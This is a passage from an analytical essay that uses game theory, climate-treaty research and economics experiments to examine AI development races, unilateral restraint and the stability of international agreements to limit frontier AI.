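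A bigger problem is that Tan compares coming first only with coming second, not with a world in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges treating the rival's acceleration as the default. If both players wait, each gets 0, which is better than −1.2. Deploying has a negative payoff everywhere in the suicide region, by Tan's definition. A player there would wait if it trusted its rival to wait, so the region is a trust dilemma. A larger D widens the range of values in which both players would prefer that nobody deployed.

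Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates this. Tan says a more destructive war does deter a first strike in a nuclear standoff, because a country strikes only if V is above (K + pD)/(1 − p), the same formula as the top of the suicide region. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that a nuclear power that waits comes to no harm, while an AGI developer that waits loses the race.

A growing prize might justify the second assumption. If both players know that the value of AGI will eventually pass 3.5, each expects the other to deploy then and has a reason to deploy slightly earlier. The other can anticipate this and deploy earlier still, and this could bring deployment forward until the value is only 1.25. Tan doesn't derive this result. The paper includes an equation for how V changes over time, but the two thresholds don't depend on it, and Tan leaves the best time to deploy for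 later research. A model of deployment timing would also have to account for safety research, which in Tan's setup makes AGI safer the longer the players wait.

### What a second racer adds

D cancels out only if a second racer adds no danger at all. When losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), racing against a racing rival is better only if

p2 − p1 < (1 − p1)W/D

With W = 1 and a 20 per cent risk from the rival alone, an actor should abstain if entering would add more than 8.9 percentage points to the risk when D is 9, 0.8 points when D is 99, or 0.08 points when D is 999. To justify joining, someone who thinks a catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than losing the race therefore has to be very sure that joining adds no risk.

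*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives one estimate of the added risk, using a model of two countries approaching superhuman AI, one of them six months behind the other. The leader alone has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A second racer raises the total to 80 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and to 99 per cent if both continue until they finish. By the formula above, a 5-point increase outweighs an even chance of winning if a catastrophe is more than five times as bad as winning is good. These inputs are illustrative. A country that starts behind has worse than even odds of winning, so joining is even less attractive for it.

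Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing could add danger. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Much of their work is also testing whether a system is too dangerous to build or release, which is of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. A race could also raise the risk of nuclear war, for instance if AI helped one side find the other's missile submarines or left commanders less time to decide.

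A supporter of racing can reply that rivals would create most of these dangers anyway. That is plausible for a small competitor joining a crowded field, but much less so for the leader, whose systems are the most powerful and whose speed determines how rushed everyone else feels.

### Whether victory would be decisive

The gain from racing also depends on the gap between W and L. Advocates of a race usually expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

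Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would be enough to dominate rivals. For example, a country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a long lead, which they think would be hard to get. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Competitors can train their own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the model outright. On a five-level scale of security, only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-equipped state, and AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025. A losing rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

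Even a large lead in software might not win a war quickly, because factories would still have to produce drones and other weapons in large numbers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence.

The main objection is that self-improving AI could turn a lead of weeks into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such sudden progress is also the hardest to control. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it doesn't make a rival's victory any safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their points is conclusive.

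If the loser could soon copy much of what the winner had built, the case for racing would be much weaker. Raising L from −1 to 0.5 in the earlier example cuts the advantage of racing from 0.8 to 0.2. Abstaining then becomes the better choice if a second racer adds only about 2 points of risk, instead of 8.9. In Tan's example with D = 9, the suicide region disappears if the second player ends up with 40 per cent of the prize. Players then don't rush to be first until AGI is worth 6.25, and by that time deploying it is worthwhile in its own right.

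Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express their case as payoffs. They begin with their opponents' prisoner's dilemma, in which T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 0. They reduce R to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and T to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is still never worse than abstaining. It has the same payoff if the rival abstains (T = C) and a higher one if the rival is certain to race (R > S). They suggest that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would count further against racing. They take no position on how to treat a rival that would race no matter what, and they think no such rival exists.

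### Whether the rival would race regardless

One objection to the argument that a rival will build it anyway is that racing affects what the rival believes. A government that sees its opponent racing may decide that mutual restraint is hopeless and that it must race to protect itself. Each side can then cite the other's racing as proof that it had no choice.

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three pieces of evidence that a race between states had not yet begun: governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. Little of this evidence applies to companies, which compete hard whatever governments do. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the American technology industry. They compare it with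 past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain from a more competitive policy exaggerated a foreign threat.

An actor doesn't need to be confident that its restraint will work. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the actor races, and that the actor's restraint has a chance q of persuading it to stop. With L = −W and the same risk from one racer or two, abstaining is better if

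q > (1 − p)W / ((1 − p)W + pD)

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Loss from catastrophe (D), with W = 1 | Chance of persuading the rival that justifies abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | More than 68% |
| 20% | 9 | More than 31% |
| 20% | 99 | More than 4% |

D matters again once the rival's conduct can be influenced. If a government puts the risk at 20 per cent and fears extinction, the argument for racing applies only if it is almost certain that its restraint would be futile. A government that sees a 5 per cent risk and a smaller loss could reasonably race even if it thought restraint had a 50 per cent chance of working.

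### What a leader's pause does to a follower

If the leader halts, a rival that depends on its discoveries might slow down even while racing as hard as it can. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower learns less from it each month as the gap shrinks.

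In a simplified version, the follower's own research advances at a constant rate a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader halts. The follower then catches up in

ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares the progress a follower borrows from the leader with the progress it makes itself. A follower six months behind would catch up in six months if it had borrowed nothing, but would need 12 months if it had been getting 80 per cent of its progress from the leader.

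However, the 12 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project. Gan infers from these two figures the share of progress that the follower must be borrowing, and does not measure it. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, that share is 81 per cent. The simplified formula would put it at 94 per cent if the follower were four months behind, and at 58 per cent if it were eight months behind. The model does establish that a leader can pause for longer if its rival relies heavily on its work.

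The leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's calibration, it stays ahead indefinitely if it devotes about 0.86 per cent of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise. If it devoted only 0.06 per cent, the share recommended in Gan's model of three competing labs, a foreign follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

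Gan compares several kinds of restraint by the leader while the follower races at full speed. The first column of results below covers the case where the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by intervening against the other's. The second covers the case where each country's AI remains a threat until that country itself finishes.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if both go on to finish |
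|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Using only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The results for the last two policies support the critics of unilateral restraint. A risk ceiling, which slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly hazard below a limit, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if the follower is ignored, but raises it from 80 to 97 per cent if the follower is included. A domestic safety rule can therefore appear to reduce risk at home while increasing the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader mostly late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up during the delay.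 The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

A pause at the start has the opposite effect because the leader uses the time to learn about safety before its systems become very powerful. If the leader spends the pause serving customers instead, it learns much less and lets the follower overtake. The benefit of pausing also depends heavily on whether the leader can end the danger once it finishes. If it can't, even the best policies in the table leave the chance of catastrophe above 85 per cent, and the two harmful policies do no worse than full speed.

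A leader can pause for longer if it guards its discoveries. If the follower picks them up at half the rate, the leader's longest pause rises from about 12 months to about 15, and the chance of catastrophe after that pause falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Without such protection, a leader that races to stay ahead also speeds up its rival's progress.

### Reasons to build that need no race

An actor that says a rival leaves it no choice may also have other reasons to build. The simplest is that it sees little danger. If its estimate of the risk is low enough, it would build even without rivals. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues interpret the question as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They warn that early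 success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

Another reason is the hope of living longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include slower ageing and cures for diseases among the benefits that supporters of AGI want sooner. A decision-maker with a 2 per cent chance of dying each year loses 2 per cent of his chance of enjoying those benefits if he waits a year. If he cares only about his own survival, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk below about 8.2 per cent. People who care about later generations have much less reason to hurry, since those generations could enjoy the benefits anyway.

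Impatience can have the same effect on an organisation. A company that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year counts next year's revenue at 83 per cent of its value and a disaster ten years away at 16 per cent. The economists Growiec and Prettner, whose work Tan summarises, find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in preventing it. Tan's result doesn't depend on impatience, because his players would rush however patient they were.

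A developer may also build because it believes it is safer than its rivals. This reason depends on having rivals, but not on there being a prize. In Tan's model, a player that puts its own risk at p and its rival's at a higher number, r, gains an extra D(r − p) from deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". A larger catastrophe now gives the player more reason to hurry. With K = 1, D = 9, p = 20 per cent and r = 30 per cent, the minimum commercial value at which the player deploys falls from 1.25 to about 0.13. If D is greater than 10, the player would deploy an AGI with no commercial value.

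Both players can hold this belief, but they can't both be right. Aschenbrenner gave a national version of it, arguing that a healthy American lead could be partly "cashed in" for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety work. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice.

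Even developers who trust each other and want only the common good may build too soon. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider agents who can each take a step that affects all of them. If each acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best for the group. Suppose releasing a system would do harm, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that someone releases it is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty.

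So the decision falls to the most optimistic developer, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where everyone else thought the item was worth less than the winner did, so the winner may have paid too much. A developer should therefore doubt its estimate if no other developer thinks the system is safe.

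Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't support the principle. The objection has some force, since many useful discoveries began with somebody ignoring a consensus. The objection matters less for AI if a single mistake could be irreversible, because the gains from ignoring a consensus elsewhere could not make up for it.

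### Telling the explanations apart

While everyone is racing, all these motives produce much the same behaviour. They would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed.

| Main reason for building | If offered a joint stop that it could check | If it learned that a catastrophe would be worse than it thought |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, with a serious fear of catastrophe | Accepts | Keeps racing while it is sure its rivals will |
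| Low estimate of the danger | Refuses | Slows down if the news is bad enough |
| Impatience, or hope of a longer life | Refuses a long stop | Slows down if the danger outweighs the cost of waiting |
| Belief in being the safer builder | Accepts | Speeds up while its rivals race |

Asking whether an actor would agree to a joint stop tests this argument better than asking whether it would stop if its rival stopped alone. An actor in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a joint stop but would keep racing if only its rival stopped.

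The unilateralist's curse requires a different test because it explains which developer builds, not what that developer wants. If the curse is affecting who builds, the developers that go ahead should estimate the risk as lower than equally well-informed developers that held back. Sharing estimates between the two groups should then change some decisions. It would do little to restrain a developer that already agreed about the danger and feared losing.

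Companies' public statements are weak evidence of why they build, since the rival is a convenient excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on the use of copyrighted material. Those rules would have cost OpenAI money whether or not China was racing. Private risk estimates would be more informative, especially if a company recorded them before it decided to build. Choices that require a sacrifice would also be more informative. A company that builds because it is more careful than others should be willing to give its safety methods to competitors, and one that wants a lead so that it has time for safety work should slow down when it is ahead.

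## Signing a treaty or staying outside it

An agreement between two actors needs both of them, but when there are ten, some can sign a treaty while the rest stay outside and still enjoy the safety that comes from the signers' restraint. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He quotes an ice hockey player who called it foolish to play without a helmet but did so anyway "because the other guys don't". The player thought nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

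Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players. In an AI race, each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, but is better off when more of the others abstain. Schelling focuses on k, the size of the smallest group whose members would gain by abstaining together even if nobody else did. Outsiders gain more than members because they get the same safety while continuing to race. If k equals the total number of developers, an agreement benefits its members only if every developer signs.

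Suppose ten developers are racing. Each one that abstains lowers everyone's expected loss by 1, including its own, and gives up 3.5 in profit and market position. If m developers abstain, each of them gains m − 3.5 compared with a race among all ten, while each developer that keeps racing gains m.

A developer that switches from racing to abstaining therefore gains 1 and loses 3.5, whatever the others do. Racing is dominant, although each of the ten would gain 6.5 if all abstained. In the two-actor notation, T = 9 (racing while the other nine abstain), C = 6.5, R = 0 and S = −2.5. Schelling's k is 4, because three developers who abstained while the rest raced would each lose 0.5, and four would each gain 0.5.

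### Why four sign and six stay out

Economists use two conditions from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues' *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983) to test whether a group of treaty signatories would last. The group is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

Whether a country benefits from leaving a treaty depends on what the remaining members do next. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes the usual way to model this. Each country first decides whether to sign, then the signers choose the action that is best for them as a group, and then the outsiders do what is best for themselves. In the example, the signers therefore abstain if there are at least four of them and race if there are fewer.

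| Signers | Gain to each signer | Gain to each outsider | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they race) | 0 | An outsider joins and gets 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Nobody joins or leaves |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | A signer leaves and gets 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | None outside | A signer leaves and gets 9 |

If one of the four signers left, the other three would go back to racing, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. If one of the six outsiders joined, it would get 1.5 instead of 4. No developer gains by switching, so a coalition of four is stable. The ten developers then gain 26 in total, out of a possible 65. The outsiders get 24 of the 26, and each gains eight times as much as a signer.

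The coalition of four holds together only because the other members would stop abstaining if one left. This threat is believable because the remaining three would each lose 0.5 if they kept abstaining. If three signers had promised to abstain no matter what, the fourth could leave and get 3, so an unconditional promise can undermine the agreement it was meant to support.

d'Aspremont and colleagues were studying cartels, in which some firms agree to produce less so that the price rises. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price. In one of their examples, the only stable cartel has three members, however many firms there are beyond that. For an industry of ten firms, if each would earn 100 under full competition, the example's formulas give each cartel member 102.3 and each outsider 104.7. A member that left would get 102.0, because the price would fall, and an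 outsider that joined would get 104.2. If all ten colluded, each would earn 133.3.

d'Aspremont and colleagues also prove that no cartel is stable if firms are so numerous that a single departure has no effect on the price. Frontier AI has few developers, so the departure of one is more likely to matter to the rest.

### Why bigger gains can mean fewer signers

The size of the stable coalition in the ten-developer example depends only on how what a developer loses by abstaining compares with the benefit each abstainer brings. If there were twenty developers, four would still sign and the other sixteen would race.

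Making restraint more valuable doesn't help either, because most developers sign the treaty only when they gain little from it. If each abstainer lowered everyone's loss by 2 instead of 1, abstaining would be worthwhile with just two signers, so the stable coalition would shrink to two, even though full membership would give everyone 16.5. If the benefit stayed at 1 and the cost of abstaining rose to 8.5, nine would sign, but full membership would be worth only 1.5 to each.

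Environmental economists reached similar conclusions. No third party can enforce a treaty between states, and both models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) indicate that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, find that stable coalitions exist but usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Payments between countries can enlarge these coalitions, but only with some form of commitment. In Barrett's 2013 model, three countries sign a treaty against gradual climate change, and each cuts its emissions three times as much as a country outside the treaty does.

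*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts this "small stable coalitions" thesis with a more optimistic "grand stable coalition" thesis, which draws on an older tradition of cooperative game theory. In the ten-developer example, all ten could stay in the treaty if they all believed that a single departure would end it, because a developer that left would then fall from 6.5 to 0. But the nine that remained could still get 5.5 each by continuing to abstain, and they would have to give that up to punish the one that left.

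This is harder to carry out than the punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, where a firm would rather race if its rival does. One of Barrett's 1994 models addresses this difficulty by requiring threats to be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the countries carrying out a punishment must not prefer to call it off and start again.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from examples with particular formulas. The coalition of four in the ten-developer example also depends on its formulas. The example assumes that staying outside is worth 2.5 more than abstaining however many others have signed, which probably makes the treaty look better than it should. Schelling notes that in whaling this advantage can grow as other crews hold back, because an outsider then catches more whales.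 An AI race may work the same way. A prize of 30, shared equally among the developers still racing, is worth 5 to each of six outsiders but 30 to a lone outsider.

### Governments that sign for their companies

Schelling also considers organisations that decide for all their members, as a government might for its country's AI companies. Suppose two governments each control five of the ten developers and care only about their own developers' total payoff. If one bloc abstains alone, each of its developers gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, which is better than the 0 they get if everyone races. If the other bloc abstains, abstaining too raises the payoff of each developer in the first bloc from 5 to 6.5. Abstaining is therefore the dominant strategy for both governments, although racing is dominant for every company they control.

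The result requires blocs of at least four developers, and it leaves out rivalry between the governments. If a bloc racing alone also gained 2 per developer from its lead, and the other bloc lost 2, racing alone would be worth 7, mutual restraint 6.5, a mutual race 0 and abstaining alone −0.5, which would put the governments back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders could also form their own treaty. If four developers have already signed one treaty, the six outsiders each get 4. Four of them could sign a second treaty, which would raise the number of developers abstaining from four to eight. The new signatories would each get 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, and the two remaining outsiders would each get 8. No member of either treaty would gain by leaving, provided that a departure makes that treaty collapse but leaves the other in place.

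Schelling adds that a first coalition can be too large for this to work. If seven developers had firmly committed to abstaining, the other three would already have a payoff of 7 each, and would get only 6.5 each if they all abstained too.

### When one racer is enough

Now suppose that the danger falls only if all ten developers abstain. If all ten join the treaty, each gains 10 from the added safety and loses 3.5 by abstaining, so each is still 6.5 better off. But if one developer keeps racing, nobody gains any safety, and the nine that abstain each lose 3.5.

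A developer that left a treaty of all ten would destroy the safety the other nine provide, and its payoff would fall from 6.5 to 0, so it stays. If nobody is abstaining, a developer that abstained alone would lose 3.5, so it doesn't. Full membership and no treaty are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

Schelling distinguishes improvements that people will keep to once they expect one another to do so from those that require coercion or an enforceable contract. Full treaty membership can last on expectations alone when safety requires all ten developers to abstain. It needs enforcement when each abstaining developer adds a little safety by itself, because a developer has a reason to leave even if it is certain that everyone else will stay.

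A developer may still find it hard to trust that nine others will abstain. It should sign only if it thinks the chance that they all will is above 35 per cent, since it gives up 3.5 for a chance of getting 10. If the others decide independently, it needs to be about 89 per cent confident in each of them. Negotiating a treaty can provide that confidence by letting everyone see who has agreed to what.

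Racing alone may also bring a prize, such as a market lead that lasts until the others notice and start racing again. A member that trusts the others to abstain leaves the treaty only if that prize is worth more than the 6.5 it gets by staying. A smaller prize still raises how confident a developer must be in the others before it abstains. If racing alone is worth 4, the developer must be 58 per cent confident that all the others will abstain, or about 94 per cent confident in each.

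The two versions of the example can be combined. Suppose full restraint is still worth 10 to each developer before costs, but part of this benefit builds up evenly with each abstainer and the rest arrives only when the last one joins. If half builds up evenly, a developer that leaves a treaty of all ten still gets 4.5 from the others' restraint. This is less than the 6.5 it gets by staying, so it has no reason to leave. Full membership remains stable until about 72 per cent of the benefit builds up evenly.

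Barrett (2013) finds the same effect in climate treaties and calls it surprising. Cutting emissions reduces gradual warming as well as the risk of a catastrophe, which ought to make countries more willing to cut. But it also means that a country that leaves the treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts, so it has less to lose by leaving.

### How closely AI fits

Each tonne of greenhouse gas a country avoids emitting reduces gradual warming a little, even if others keep polluting. But restraint in AI may bring little benefit until almost everyone joins, because a single system that escaped human control could harm people everywhere. In Gan's two-country model, if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, one country holding back alone removes only 5 percentage points of risk. The remaining 75 disappear only if both hold back.

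If this is right, an outsider has much less to gain by free riding on an AI treaty than on a climate treaty. Anthropic has promised to follow its own recommendations if other developers do. That promise makes sense for a developer that thinks everyone must abstain, but it would go against the interests of a developer in the original ten-developer example, where each does best by racing when all the others abstain.

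The resemblance weakens if every racer adds substantial risk. In Gan's model, if both countries remain dangerous until they finish, one country's restraint lowers the risk by 24 points. A country outside the treaty can then race while benefiting from the others' restraint.

Some outsiders may also be too weak to affect the outcome. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* observes that avoiding a climate threshold may require cuts by large emitters such as China and the United States. Each of them has an incentive to cut if it is confident that enough others will, because its own cuts would prevent the catastrophe. A small emitter whose cuts make no difference has no such incentive.

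Suppose the danger from AI falls if any eight of the ten developers abstain. Eight signers would then get 6.5 each, and the two outsiders would get 10 each. No signer would leave, because that would bring the danger back, but every developer would prefer to be one of the two outsiders. The negotiators would have to settle which eight sign, a contest that resembles chicken more than a stag hunt.

A country that stays outside a treaty may later become strong enough to threaten it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO that limits the computing power used to train AI, with some weaker countries staying outside. If one of those countries acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit, it would be roughly level with the leading signatories, which might then want to withdraw. Finke recommends requiring four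 months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. Signatories should therefore be able to stay ahead while the outsider builds. A longer notice period would make the treaty harder to leave but could also make countries more reluctant to sign.

A leading state may have less reason to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simple choice facing two states. An agreement preserves the present balance of power and avoids the major risks, while a race eventually makes one state dominant unless a catastrophe harms them both. With the values used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe), a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning should join if the race carries more than about a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe. For a state that is certain to win, the threshold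 is 10 per cent, as before. The same thresholds apply to a member deciding whether to break the agreement, if breaking it first would give it those chances of winning.

The need for every developer's cooperation also gives the most sceptical one a veto. A developer that values universal restraint at less than the 3.5 it gives up by abstaining won't sign, however much the others fear a catastrophe. In the original example, its refusal lowers each of the others' payoff by 1, but when everyone must abstain, they lose the whole treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore provides for action against outsiders. Members can use diplomacy and sanctions against a "rogue actor" that is working towards superintelligence, and may go on to disrupt its work by other means.

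### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In the version of the example where all ten developers must abstain, each knows that nine are not enough. Experiments on climate cooperation show how people act when they know that a danger point exists but not where it is.

In his 2013 paper, Barrett describes an early experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Students in groups of six each received €40 and could contribute some of it to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett suspects that the others failed mainly because the players couldn't communicate.

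He calculates that a treaty could have solved their problem. If one player left a treaty of all six, the other five would do best to contribute €84 between them. The player that left would then pay the missing €36, because keeping €4 is as good as a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40. It would have kept €20 by staying. The members can therefore punish a deserter by contributing less, but AI developers couldn't do the same if everyone had to abstain completely. The remaining members could only try to persuade the deserter to stop.

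In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. They did not mention climate change to the players. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every player lost a larger sum. Before buying, the players each proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

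The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each:

| Chips needed | Loss if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, the players knew only that every value in it was equally likely. The actual number was set by spinning a wheel after they had bought their chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but all 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

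The payoffs explain the difference. If the group needs 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each, the tenth can complete the purchase for €6. Buying nothing would save that €6 but lose the player €15.75. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is certain to avoid the loss only if everyone buys 20 chips. A player's last chip costs €1. It lowers the chance of the loss by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player, and pays the player another €0.05. The player is therefore better off not buying it, although it would be worth €2 to the group. The same is true of the other expensive chips. Without them the group can't get past 100, and then even the cheap chips aren't worth their price to the player who buys them.

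Players also kept their pledges far more often when they knew the threshold. In that case, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had fallen far short. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets on average, but only 18 per cent kept their pledges in one version and 25 per cent in the other. They used proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to buy chips.

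Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Their formula divides the loss by the cost of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 it returns to the buyer:

15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8

Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than this. They report results for 500 students in five versions of the game, all with an average threshold of 150:

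| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 10, all but six groups were certain to avoid the loss, and those six each had at least a 30 per cent chance. Every group suffered the loss with a range of 20, so the change comes between 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

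The same is largely true of the ten-developer example. Suppose the developers don't know how many of them must abstain before the danger falls, but consider every number in a certain range equally likely. Restraint is still worth 10 to each developer if enough of them abstain.

| Number that must abstain | Stable coalition | Chance that the danger falls | Gain to each signer | Gain to each outsider |
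|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.5 | None outside |
| 9 or 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.5 | None outside |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 67% | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 7 | 40% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.5 | 4 |

The last row is the original example again. If the number required could be anything from one to ten, each developer that abstains raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 to everyone. Nobody would leave the treaty if the required number were certain, but with this uncertainty most developers would not join.

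AI developers face at least this much uncertainty. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe, or how much development would have to slow to prevent one. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can advance along the safety threshold partly because they know where it is. If real companies disagreed about where it is, each could argue that one more model would be safe.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate more when a threshold's location is unknown than when there is no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also bought far more chips than the zero that theory predicts, though many bought only the ten cheap ones. Warnings of a catastrophe might therefore persuade companies to take inexpensive precautions but not to stop building.

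Students playing once for a few euros are a weak guide to how governments would act, and Barrett and Dannenberg's formula suggests one reason AI might turn out better. A group can tolerate more uncertainty when it stands to lose more. If players had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that expected a catastrophe to kill everyone could therefore have reason to keep a treaty without knowing where the danger starts. They would need to know this much more precisely if they expected something more like a serious industrial accident.

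## Treaty terms that change the payoffs

Outsiders benefit from the restraint of a treaty's members without having to hold back themselves, so few will join a treaty that only requires restraint. Negotiators can add terms that make restraint more rewarding (raising C or S) or make it less profitable to race while others hold back (lowering T). Some terms also lower R, the payoff each actor expects without an agreement.

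### Waiting for signatures, or for a warning

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough actors have signed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required ratification by 11 countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Under such a clause, an early signer never has to abstain alone, so S, the payoff for abstaining alone, doesn't affect the decision to sign.

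A treaty that binds neither actor until both have signed makes a large difference in a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, an actor had to be 44 per cent confident that its rival would abstain before it would abstain itself. Under this treaty, an actor that signs gets 0 if its rival also signs and −1.80 if the rival refuses, the same as if it had not signed itself. It should therefore sign even if it thinks the rival probably won't.

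The clause gives signatories no reason to comply, though. With a 5 per cent risk, the same two actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would sign, because each gets 0 from mutual restraint and −0.45 from a mutual race, but each could then get 0.50 by breaking the treaty. A holdout may also doubt that the others would let the treaty lapse. In the ten-developer example, nine developers would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth.

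A treaty clause that only counts participating countries would mean little for AI, because most countries have no frontier developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to superintelligence, estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The clause would therefore need to name both countries, and most others would need to join soon afterwards.

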